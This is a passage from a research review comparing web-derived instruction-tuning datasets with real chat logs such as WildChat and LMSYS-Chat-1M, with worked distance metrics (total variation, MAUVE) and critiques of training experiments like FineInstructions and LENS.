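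It is less clear that individuals learn what an assistant does well and change their requests to match. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months of 2024. Users as a whole moved towards more complex work, with simple lookups falling from 62% to 49% of conversations and requests to write or edit something rising from 6% to 12%. Individual users' histories mostly did not show similar changes. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, which was about a third of the change across all users. Most of the overall change came from newcomers, who used Copilot differently from the start.

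The number of different purposes and topics for which people used Copilot fell by 10–30% between the first and last quarters of a user's history. People may have kept the uses that worked and given up the rest, or they may have tried a few things out of curiosity and then stopped experimenting. WildChat's less active users instead broadened their use, although it is harder to tell individual users apart in that dataset.

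Evidence from ChatGPT suggests more change. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is cumulative, so it includes kinds of task that users tried and then dropped. *How People Use ChatGPT* provides a better test. It found that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of people who joined at the same time, rather than from differences between older and newer groups. This conflicts with the Copilot result, although the services and periods differ. A group's average can also shift because some members leave or write less, so Hicke and Tomlinson's method of following individuals is a stronger test of whether a person changes. Their averages could still hide individual changes in opposite directions.

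How people phrase requests is a separate matter from what they ask for. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 WildChat users who had each made at least four requests in separate conversations. They separated each request from the words around it. In one user's message, for example, the request was "a template email for school" and the phrasing was "i need". The researchers then used an embedding model to compare each part with the same person's earlier ones, and counted a new type whenever it was far enough from all of them. For regular users, the average number of types after i conversations was close to

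request types ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

phrasing types ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450.

After 20 conversations, a typical regular user had made about 14 kinds of request but had used only three or four ways of phrasing them. Most of the variety in phrasing appeared within the first five conversations.

This is good evidence that people form habits quickly, but weaker evidence that they adapt to the assistant. Different people settled on different phrasings and did not become more alike over time, whereas their phrasing should have converged if they had been learning a best way to ask ChatGPT. The model did have some influence, since people began to vary their wording again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

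Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people's early conversations shape their later ones. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. But people who are polite at first are probably polite later anyway. They tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each person their own underlying tendency to use a word. Because each person has only one set of first conversations, the model cannot fully separate the effect of those conversations from the person's existing habits. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show cause and effect.

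These studies support the view that both the product and users' habits affect which needs appear in a log and how they are expressed. They do not show that most people learn to ask for whatever the assistant does best. A more serious gap is that logs omit the needs people never bring to the assistant. Measuring those would take surveys or diaries of what people wanted help with, including when they asked nobody.

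### The costs of using logs

People tell assistants about their health, jobs and families, so publishing a log carries risks. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in at least ten languages, though WildChat contains 68. Removing a name may still leave a story that the person's friends would recognise. The researchers also replaced each internet address with a code that stays the same every time the address appears, so others can still link conversations that probably came from one person. The research on habits and repeated story requests depends on these links, but they also make it easier to combine details about someone's life.

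The collections differ in what their users agreed to. WildChat's users agreed specifically to publication, whereas Zheng and colleagues relied on terms of use, which many people accept without reading. ShareGPT's users chose to make their conversations public, but they did not thereby agree to let a company train a model on them. Nobody sought consent from third parties, such as a colleague whose email a user pasted in. Asking for consent also changes the sample, because people who know researchers will publish their words may take their most private questions elsewhere.

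Providers avoid some of these problems by not releasing the messages. According to the United Nations University, OpenAI's researchers studied users' characteristics in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. Hicke and Tomlinson reported figures only for groups of more than 200. As a result, independent researchers can't check how the classifiers labelled particular messages or train models on them, even though these logs represent ordinary users best.

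Public logs also contain a lot of material that developers would not want a model to copy. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. When Zhao and colleagues looked at messages that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic, so a developer who relied on a single detector would miss many. Some users pasted in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. A few hundred people sent one such prompt 3,903 times, and 62% of the attempts produced a reply that a detector flagged. Stricter filtering can also remove too much. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 863 conversations flagged for self-harm, and a developer who deletes everything flagged will also delete any from people looking for help.

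The responses in these logs are out of date too. GPT-3.5 responded in 76% of WildChat's conversations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-13B, a small open model trained on ShareGPT conversations, responded in nearly half of the conversations, and GPT-4 in fewer than 1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts and having other models answer them again. This works well for a person's first message, but later messages often react to the original answer. For example, "No, the second one" makes no sense if the new model has offered different options. Developers can keep the old answer as context, discard everything after the first message, or have a model write a new follow-up, which would be a synthetic request.

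## How far apart are the two distributions?

Researchers can measure the gap between a set of web-derived tasks and a log by labelling both with one list of categories and comparing the shares. The total variation distance reduces the comparison to one number, half the sum of the absolute differences in shares:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Here p(c) and q(c) are the shares of category c in the two collections. The distance is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the collections have no category in common. The formula halves the sum because a surplus in one category means a shortage in another, so the full sum counts every mismatch twice. The distance is also the fraction of one collection that would have to change category to match the other.

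### How the categories change the answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sorts 100 web-derived tasks and 100 logged requests into four categories.

| Kind of request | Web-derived tasks | Logged requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Advice | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Writing or editing | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Coding | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The differences add up to 50 points, so the distance is 0.25. Two other researchers get different distances from the same 200 messages because they use different categories. One uses only two categories, combining questions with advice (70 against 55) and writing with coding (30 against 45), and gets 0.15. The other splits "writing or editing" in two and keeps the other three original categories. Of the web-derived tasks, 18 ask for new text and 2 ask for edits to existing text, compared with 12 and 18 of the logged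 requests. The differences are now 6 and 16 instead of a single 10, so the distance rises to 0.31.

A reported distance means little without the list of categories used to compute it, because the distance depends on how fine the categories are. Splitting a category either increases the distance or leaves it unchanged. The distance is always 0 with a single category, and it would be close to 1 for almost any two collections if every distinct wording had its own category.

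Even two random samples from the same log will also be some distance apart by chance. If there are k equally common categories and n requests in each sample, that distance averages roughly √((k − 1)/(πn)). With 20 categories, it is about 0.17 for 200 requests per sample and about 0.03 for 5,000. A distance of 0.2 measured from a small sample may therefore be mostly chance. The simplest check is to split the log in half and measure the distance between the halves.

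### Comparing texts without fixed categories

A program can also form the groups. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used score based on this approach for comparing machine-written text with human text. The program converts every text into an embedding (a list of numbers), pools the two collections, and sorts the texts into clusters of similar ones. It then treats the clusters as categories and calculates what share of each collection falls in each one.

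MAUVE compares the shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c)/Q(c)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is large when clusters that are common in P are rare in Q, and infinite if Q has nothing in a cluster where P has something. To avoid infinite values, MAUVE measures the divergence of each collection from a blend of the two, λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the blend gets closer to P and further from Q, and the two divergences trace a curve. The score is the area under that curve after rescaling, and a higher score means that the collections are more alike. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Hicke and Tomlinson used to compare WildChat with Bing Copilot, is a simpler related measure that averages the two divergences from an even blend.

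MAUVE doesn't require anyone to choose categories, but other choices affect its score. *SOL* (2026) found that the score varies with the number of texts and clusters. It was still changing at 5,000 texts with the standard setting of one cluster for every ten texts. One common way of making the embeddings also misses changes at the beginning or in the middle of a text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data that protects privacy, recommends first comparing two separate parts of the real data, using the same sample sizes as in the main comparison. That score is the highest that synthetic data can realistically reach. The guide also notes that stronger embeddings widen the gap between real and synthetic text.

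The effect of the embedding is clearest in a study of user simulators, which are language models that play the part of a person talking to an assistant. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and used a model to identify each user's goal. They gave these goals to 24 simulators, which then held their own conversations. When the team embedded the raw conversations, the simulators looked very similar to real users, which is unsurprising because they had the same goals and so talked about the same things.

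The team then had a model describe how each user behaved, such as how fully they specified requests and how they reacted to answers, and embedded those descriptions instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulators and real users ranged from 0.25 to 0.61 on coding and from 0.41 to 0.66 on writing, compared with only 0.02 to 0.03 between real users with similar goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, missed behaviours such as terse messages and blunt orders on coding tasks, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed.

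A simple classifier could distinguish real users from simulated ones with at least 91% accuracy for every simulator. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has accuracy ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance, so 91% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.82 between the embedded descriptions. Some of this gap may arise because the simulators talked to a 2026 model while WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people react differently to better answers. Still, the study shows that two collections can match closely in topic while differing greatly in how people ask.

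*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct comparison between web text and chat logs. Ni and colleagues trained a model to find queries in Common Crawl and collected about two million. They embedded samples of 1,000 from these queries and from several chat logs, then mapped them in two dimensions. ShareGPT conversations were the closest to the web queries, with what they call a "minor discrepancy". LMSYS-Chat-1M was more technical.

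By this measure the gap is small, but the map mostly reflects topics, so it would barely show differences in tone or completeness. The team also tuned its detector partly on how well it recognised real user queries, which would favour web sentences that already resembled them. The study suggests that people's questions on the web cover much the same subjects as the conversations they share. It does not test whether the same is true of training sets made from the web, because it used the questions as they appeared there, before any pipeline had selected or rewritten them.

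### Academic datasets and shared conversations

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison by kind of task. It compared 94,145 samples from ShareGPT with 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face. The samples are pieces of about 51,000 conversations, so a long conversation counts more than once. (This is not the Ouyang who led the InstructGPT work.)

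For each sample, GPT-4 named the subject, summarised the request in a sentence and then named the task in its own words. This produced 13,783 different task names, such as "recipe suggestions" and "cooking tips", which the team merged into broader types. Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and judged none of them incorrect, though some were only partly correct.

Over 80% of the datasets drew on Wikipedia and news. More than two-thirds were for question answering or text classification, which means choosing a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. ShareGPT users almost always wanted free-form text instead. Help with writing accounted for 21.3% of the samples and help with code for 19.9%. About 23% more were six kinds of request that Ouyang and colleagues consider neglected in research: analysis (7.3%), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%),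 advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%). One person wanted a route from London to Nice and back to Calais in an electric car, with no more than five hours' driving a day. Another said their father called them names and had threatened to throw them out, and asked whether to be concerned.

These figures can't be turned into a total variation distance, because the conversations and datasets were labelled differently. GPT-4 read the conversations to identify tasks, but the team relied on the descriptions that came with the datasets. Each dataset also counted once, whether it had a few hundred examples or several million. "Free-form text" describes the form of the answer, while "question answering" describes the purpose of the request, so asking ChatGPT why the Roman Empire fell fits both. Part of the apparent gap comes from this difference in definitions.

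The datasets are also only a proxy for web-derived tasks. Researchers built many of them to train or test programs on a single task, before general-purpose assistants were expected. They share some source material with web-derived tasks, but a pipeline that pairs pages with editing requests, like Jiang and colleagues', would produce a different mix of tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that academic collections neglected much of what ChatGPT's early users wanted, but weaker evidence about today's training sets.

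### Generated questions and real searches

Two studies from 2026 compare questions that a model wrote from documents with questions that people asked about the same documents. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the Danish National Encyclopedia's AI system, which answers questions by searching about 240,000 articles. They compared 1,000 real queries from the system's logs with three synthetic sets of the same size.

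GPT-5.2 wrote the first set of questions from the encyclopedia's articles. It had real queries as examples of style, but its instructions required every question to make sense on its own. An older model then rewrote each question twice, once as a short keyword phrase and once as a natural question.

| | Real queries | First set | Keyword set | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5.5 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
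| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Distance from real queries, by length | – | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Distance from real queries, by keyword style | – | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The last two rows are total variation distances calculated from the published shares. The length distance uses five bands, from a single word to 16 words or more, and the keyword-style distance uses two categories, yes and no. The first set is the furthest from real queries by length, with a typical query more than three times as long, but it is almost identical to them by keyword style. A developer who checked only one of these measures could pick the wrong set.

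The keyword set has nearly the same median length as the real queries, but its lengths vary too little. Single-word queries make up 8.8% of the real queries and 0.2% of the keyword set, while queries of 16 words or more make up 6.6% and 0.5%, respectively. The rewriting prompt asked for five to ten words, so the model was unlikely to produce queries this short or this long.

Hussain and Nielbo also found that the synthetic queries led to a large overestimate of how often the system needed its more resource-intensive search methods. But they studied one search-based system in one language, and its users seem to treat it like a search box, typing things like "human anatomy". Users of a general assistant often write far more, so the finding that real requests are shorter than synthetic ones may not apply to them.

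In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared generated questions with students' questions by kind of request as well as form. They were building a chatbot for a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology, and used a Google tool to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know, and collected 322 questions from 89 people. Two people who knew the faculty's website well sorted the students' questions into categories, and finalized the categories before applying them to the generated questions.

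The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the topic shares of the students' questions and those of the generated questions was 0.203 bits, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. This implies a total variation distance between 0.20 and 0.52. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the tool's, while internships made up 2.2% of the students' questions and 9.7% of the tool's. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones.

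Kucia and Gawlik checked whether the size of the samples could explain the gap. Random subsets of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits on average, so chance in sampling the generated questions explains little of it. The students' sample is less certain, because many of the 89 students supplied several questions and a different group might have asked about other things, but a gap of this size is still unlikely to be due to chance.

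Generating more questions would not have closed the gap. A random 165 of the generated questions already covered 93% of the categories that the full set reached, and most of the rest were similar questions about other pages. Of the students' questions, 49% could not be matched to any page because they depended on personal circumstances or live information, or were too ambiguous. This selection effect is expected when every generated question must have an answer in a document.

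The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7, though people may write more tersely in a survey than to a chatbot. The study also used the tool's default settings, and a developer could presumably have got short questions about timetables by asking for them.

### The comparison that is missing

Neither study concerns training data for a general assistant. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison that uses a single scheme to label both a web-derived training set and a public chat log, and the existing results can't be combined to make one. In their paper on attributed grounding, Zhu and colleagues compare the web-derived MAmmoTH2 data with WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, but only on message length and variety of vocabulary. Patel and colleagues labelled their FineInstructions templates by subject, but a template can belong to several subjects, so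 the shares need not add up to 100% and can't be used to calculate total variation distance.

The comparison would not need new data, since FineInstructions and WildChat are both public. A researcher could start with several thousand random examples from each. The FineInstructions examples should come from the final training set, because earlier stages contain requests that are filtered out before training. The researcher should also remove prompts sent by scripts from WildChat and calculate the share of each type of request there both by message and by user.

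The scheme should label topic, kind of task and form separately. Its categories should come from both collections and be fixed before the main labelling begins. If they came only from web-derived tasks, there might be no suitable category for a message like "3am again", which would end up under "other" or "health". If they came only from logs, many different kinds of exam question could be lumped together. Useful labels for form include whether the request makes sense on its own, whether it refers to the user's own text or files, and whether it omits something the assistant needs to know.

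The person or model labeling a message should not be told which collection it came from. Even random errors reduce the measured distance, which shrinks by a fifth if a classifier assigns one label in five at random, regardless of the source. Errors that are more common in one collection are worse, because they can create a gap that isn't there. A classifier may well do better on carefully written questions than on hurried fragments, so people would have to check samples from both collections.

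The researcher would also need more than one log. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) divides WildChat by time, user group and location to build 192 pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair representing past use and the other new use. Requests vary even within one service, and the differences between services can be large, as Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison of WildChat with Copilot showed. If a web-derived training set were no further from WildChat than Copilot's requests are, that distance alone would be a poor reason to think the set unsuitable for training. A much better reason would be that the set almost entirely lacks a type of request that is common in every log. A table of each request type's share would reveal this gap, which a single distance would not.

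## Does training on closer matches produce better assistants?

A training set can lack a common type of request without harming the assistant if the model generalizes to that type from other examples. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. The relevant experiments usually change both the requests and the responses, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the requests.

### Two views of what instruction tuning teaches

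On one view, instruction tuning teaches a model what a good response to each kind of request looks like. Training on thousands of exam questions would teach it to give worked solutions, but not that a message from someone upset at 3am calls for a few kind words.

Some comparisons fit this view. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter version of MAmmoTH2, which Yue and colleagues trained on their mostly exam-style questions from the web. MAmmoTH2 scored slightly higher than Tulu 3's own instruction-tuned model of the same size on the MMLU exam, 63.6 to 62.1. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares responses to open-ended requests, it scored lower, 6.5 to 12.4. Both models started from versions of Meta's Llama 3, but their training sets differ in many ways, so the difference in requests may not explain these results.

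*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Models that other teams had trained to reason about mathematics averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 across four tests of chat and creative writing. Models of about the same size that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on chat requests averaged between 42.4 and 54.1.

The opposing view is that a model learns nearly everything in pre-training, and instruction tuning only shows it what style to respond in. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues supported this view by training a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its responses compared well with those of assistants that had far more training. Three-quarters of the examples were web-derived tasks, taken from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the how-to site wikiHow.

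In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained models on responses without the instructions, and the models still followed instructions. Models trained on a single narrow task, such as writing poems, could also respond sensibly to a request for a recipe.

These results show that a model can learn to respond to requests in general from very limited training data, but not that it responds as well as it would after training on closer matches. In Hewitt and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary instruction tuning still performed better. For example, a model that can write recipes after training on poems may still be poor at noticing when someone needs reassurance.

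Results from Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the kind of training example can matter more than the number. They took a Llama model that had only been pre-trained and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 WildChat requests. It averaged 15.6 on three chat tests, compared with 10.1 for Meta's assistant version of the same model, which had learned from more than 25 million examples. However, their model also learned indirectly from a large collection of human preferences, because a second model trained on those preferences scored its responses during training.

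### FineInstructions on equal tokens

Patel and colleagues tested whether web-derived tasks work better when their wording comes from real queries. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages. One model was trained on the pages themselves, another on rephrased versions, a third on Nemotron-CC's questions and answers about the pages, a fourth on Nemotron-CC's full mix of rewritten text, and a fifth on FineInstructions alone.

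| Training text | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions' win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased pages | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Questions about the pages | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC's full mix | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

MixEval is a selection of questions from academic tests. MT-Bench-101 scores responses to more open-ended requests out of 10, and the win rates come from AlpacaEval. FineInstructions led on every measure. Its MixEval score was 9.0 points higher than that of standard pre-training on the original pages, a relative gain of about 38%, and 5.9 points higher than that of the questions about the pages. On a smaller collection of 23 billion tokens, which the models read four times, it scored 31.7 against 17.8 for standard pre-training,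 a gain of 78%. (The paper's text gives the two gains as 39% and 69%, which match its results for an unfiltered version of the data.)

The MixEval gain is less relevant to users than it looks. About two-thirds of the FineInstructions model's lead over the model trained on questions about the pages comes from two component tests, MMLU and DROP (questions about a passage). On TriviaQA, the largest component and a test of remembered facts, the FineInstructions model scored 20.9 and the other model scored 23.0. The FineInstructions model may have been better at interpreting test questions, but it doesn't seem to have recalled more facts.

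AlpacaEval's requests are closer to what people ask an assistant. On that test, the model trained on FineInstructions beat the model trained on questions about the pages more often than it beat the model trained on the original pages, even though the question-trained model had scored higher than the page-trained one on MixEval. Training on a narrow set of factual questions may therefore raise a model's exam scores while making it worse at open-ended requests. This is only an inference from how each model did against the FineInstructions model, because Patel and colleagues did not compare the question-trained and page-trained models directly.

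These results don't isolate the effect of realistic requests, because Patel and colleagues also changed several other things. FineInstructions' answers are mostly excerpts from web pages and tend to be long, whereas the other question sets often call for a short answer or a choice from a list. Its questions make sense on their own, while the others come after the source document and can depend on it. Only FineInstructions used a model to judge answers and remove the weaker ones.

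Patel and colleagues also trained a model on the unfiltered data, which shows the judge's effect separately. Filtering barely changed the MixEval score, which was 33.3 without it. On AlpacaEval, though, the unfiltered model beat standard pre-training only 54.9% of the time. Removing weak answers therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of FineInstructions' lead over standard pre-training on open-ended requests.

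The comparison also stops before instruction tuning. The model trained on original pages was tested in an "Instruction" and "Answer" layout that had rarely, if ever, appeared in its training data. Patel and colleagues read the responses and found that all the models handled the layout reasonably well, but ordinary instruction tuning would have taught it to every model and might have narrowed the gap. The benefit may also shrink as models get larger. FineInstructions' win rate over standard pre-training was 65.1% with 300 million parameters and 59.0% with 7 billion. At the larger size, it scored slightly lower than standard pre-training on MT-Bench-101, 4.3 against 4.4, but still led on MixEval.

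A cleaner experiment would make two datasets from the same pages, with the same answer rules and the same filter, but with templates from real queries in one and from academic tasks in the other. Until someone runs it, FineInstructions is good evidence that its method as a whole works better than the alternatives, but weak evidence that realistic requests are the reason.

### Training on some users and testing on others

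In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) asked whether training a model on one set of logged requests prepares it for another. Their framework, LENS, divides the English part of WildChat by month, by place, and by user group. Users are grouped by when they first used the service and how many messages they sent a day.

Seegmiller and Preum trained 81 models, starting from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained them on opening messages from WildChat, paired with the responses from OpenAI's models. In each of 192 settings, they compared a mismatched model with an "oracle", a model trained on data from the same source as the test requests. Both models responded to 100 requests, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. The table gives average results and MAUVE scores, which measure how closely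 the mismatched model's training requests resembled the test requests. For comparison, two random samples of WildChat score 0.96 against each other.

| Mismatched model trained on | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum average the three loss rates to 73% and describe this as a large drop in performance, but a loss rate measures how often responses are judged worse, not how much worse they are. If a judge would give the oracle's responses 8.0 out of 10 every time and the other model's responses 7.9, the second model would lose every comparison, although its responses were only about 1% worse.

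If the judge in the months experiment had favored each model equally often, each would have lost about 41% of comparisons. The mismatched models lost 44%, so being out of date made very little difference. Seegmiller and Preum also found that the losses tended to grow as the time gap widened, which makes a small real effect plausible.

User groups resembled each other slightly more than months did, as measured by MAUVE, yet models trained on a different group lost twice as often as models trained on earlier months, and almost never won. If distance between request distributions caused the losses, the models trained on a different group should have lost less often. Tokyo and California show the same pattern. Their requests were unusually similar, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and the Tokyo model lost 77% of comparisons on Californian requests. That is better than the 88% average for places, but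 models trained on earlier months lost only 44% at the same MAUVE score.

The amount of training data cannot explain this, because the two models in each comparison were trained on the same number of examples (10,000 for months and user groups, 5,000 for places). Better responses in some groups' data cannot explain it either. If one group had received more of its responses from GPT-4, a model trained on that group's data should have done well on other groups' requests, but each group's model lost heavily on them.

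The design of the months experiment explains part of the difference. The oracle for a given month trained on a random sample from all the months up to and including it, so by the twelfth month only about a twelfth of its examples came from the test month. The mismatched model also trained on the earlier months, so the two training sets were similar. In the user-group experiment, the oracle trained only on data from the right group, and the mismatched model trained only on data from a wrong one. MAUVE doesn't capture this because it compares the mismatched model's data with the test requests and doesn't measure how much better the oracle's data fit.

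Repeated templates probably explain more. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they do not mention removing near-duplicates or keeping each person's messages entirely in either the training set or the test set. An oracle could therefore have been trained on a request nearly identical to a test request from the same person. When Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of requests by hand, they saw several variations of one heavy user's template. Karvonen and colleagues also found that WildChat has many such templates.

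The samples from different places may have the same problem. Both Pennsylvania requests printed in the paper are for scripts about college sports teams, and both Massachusetts requests are for a "vividly detailed" story. These look more like the habits of one or two people than of a state. Templates could also explain the milder result for samples from different months, since a template that someone used all year would be in both models' training data.

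Still, templates probably don't explain the whole result. They could produce a loss rate of 87% only if they affected most of the test requests, including those from people who sent few messages. The loss rates are also surprisingly similar across user groups. The standard deviation for each base model was between 2 and 4 percentage points, about what chance would produce with 100 test requests per setting. MAUVE scores between the groups varied widely, so closer groups should have lost noticeably less often.

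This uniformity could mean that something in the procedure favoured the oracle. Model judges can be biased towards the response shown first, and the paper does not mention swapping the order. But the same judge gave a nearly even result when the groups were months, so order alone is an unlikely cause. Comparing two models trained on different samples from the same group would be a simple control, because each should win equally often. Seegmiller and Preum calculated MAUVE scores for random pairs of datasets but reported no loss rates for them.

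The conclusion that instruction-following doesn't transfer between users is therefore too strong. The months experiment suggests a small loss in performance, and the other two need repeating with near-duplicates removed and users kept separate. All three compare logged requests with other logged requests, so they cannot show how a model trained on web-derived tasks would do.

### Separating the request from the response

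Researchers can isolate the effect of the requests only if they keep the source of the responses the same. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They asked whether instruction tuning still needs requests written by people, now that models can write both sides of a conversation.

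The human requests are about 454,000 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with the old responses replaced with responses from newer models. The synthetic requests come from *Magpie* (2024), which gives a chat model only the marker that comes before a user's message. The model then continues the text by writing a user message itself.

Ma and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on equal numbers of either human or synthetic requests. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which a model judge scores the answers out of 10. With about 49,000 examples and responses written by Llama 3.1 405B, the model trained on human requests scored 6.20 and the one trained on synthetic requests scored 5.61. With 200,000 examples and responses from Gemma 2 27B, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

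That is a lead of 0.6 to 0.7 points, well above the variation of about 0.1 between repeated runs of the test. It probably overstates the benefit of real requests, for two reasons. A model judge picked the 49,000 human examples from a pool about nine times as large, and this selection may have been stricter than the one used for the synthetic examples. Any MT-Bench questions that users had copied into LMSYS-Chat-1M could also have widened the lead.

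The advantage also depended on the model. With larger datasets of unequal size, three of four base models got better overall scores when trained on human requests than on synthetic ones. The fourth, OLMo 2, scored 6.49 with human requests and 6.85 with synthetic ones. It did better with human requests on the first question of each pair but worse on the second, perhaps because only the synthetic set had conversations with several turns.

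Even where real requests helped, the reason could be their variety. *Magpie* compares its method with Self-Instruct, an older method that expands a small set of starting examples. The same model wrote 100,000 examples with each method, and training on Magpie's gave clearly better results on every test. *Magpie* found that Self-Instruct's requests stayed close to the patterns of the starting examples. Both sets were synthetic, so a set of requests can improve a great deal without coming from real users. Half a million messages from real users are likely to be more varied than either set.

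In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the responses mattered far more than the requests. The Llama model scored 4.15 when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M with its original 2023 responses, using the best one where there were several, and 6.82 when trained on the same requests with new responses from Llama 3.1 405B. Replacing the responses raised the score about four times as much as replacing synthetic requests with human ones.

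Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, found something similar on a larger scale. They had more than 50 open models respond to the user messages in WildChat, then trained separate copies of a Llama model, each on 250,000 conversations from one of these models. The user messages always came from WildChat, but scores on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 13.4 with responses from Command R+ to 41.0 with responses from Qwen2.5-72B. Model size was a poor predictor of the score, since Command R+ was the largest of the six models compared.

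Some of that range reflects style. Feuer and Hegde found that the model trained on Qwen's responses used bold text 808 times when answering MT-Bench questions, compared with 331 for a model trained on Llama 3.3's. The judge tended to call the first model's responses comprehensive and detailed. A person who types "coffee at 4, still up, is that why" may not want a comprehensive or detailed answer, so a higher score from a judge doesn't always mean a better assistant.

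Feuer and Hegde also built a training mix called Re-Wild, which contains 246,750 WildChat conversations with Qwen's responses, 99,800 exam questions and 20,000 algebra problems. A Llama model trained on it did better on average across nine tests than one trained on Tulu 3's mix, which is about two and a half times as large. This is weak evidence for training on logged requests, because both mixes contain them and more than a quarter of Re-Wild is exam questions. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) lists WildChat among the sources of Tulu 3's 939,344 examples. Given how much the responding model matters, Qwen's responses are a more likely explanation for the result than WildChat's requests.

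### Removing real requests

When the Tulu 3 team left WildChat out of the training data, their 8-billion-parameter model's average over 12 measures fell from 60.1 to 58.9. Five training runs that differed only in their random seed had averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The AlpacaEval 2 score had the largest proportional drop, from 12.4 to 7.5, while safety improved slightly. Leaving out WildChat removed its responses as well as its requests and made the training set smaller, so the drop cannot be attributed to the missing requests alone.

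Leaving out synthetic requests lowered the average about as much, to 58.6, but affected different tests. The team had asked a model to write these requests from the point of view of many invented people, targeting skills such as mathematics and following exact instructions. Without them, the score on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, dropped from 72.8 to 53.6, while AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.4 to 13.5. Examples helped most on tests that resembled them, whether a person or a model had written the examples. This supports the case for matching, but it also means that a developer who knows which requests are missing can write some of them.

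Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner comparison because the dataset only has to supply requests. The model writes its own responses, which are scored by a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Bhaskar and colleagues used this method to train the same Llama model separately on three sets of requests, with the same reward model each time. Averaged over three chat tests, the model scored 35.4 with requests from WildChat, 32.2 with those from UltraFeedback (a popular collection for this kind of training), and 25.5 with a random sample of Tulu 3's requests.

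Training on WildChat's requests gave the best scores on all three tests. The lead over the Tulu 3 sample was largest on WildBench, at 38.1 to 22.2, which is unsurprising because WildBench's tasks come from WildChat. But on PopQA, a separate test of obscure facts, WildChat's requests gave the lowest score of the three sets of requests.

Most of the 10-point gap between WildChat and the Tulu 3 sample probably comes from differences in the kind of task. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the sample's many mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts, which a developer could remove without using any logs. The 3-point gap between WildChat and UltraFeedback is a better estimate of how much real requests help, though it may still be too high because UltraFeedback's requests are also simpler.

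## What does the mismatch mean for emotional support?

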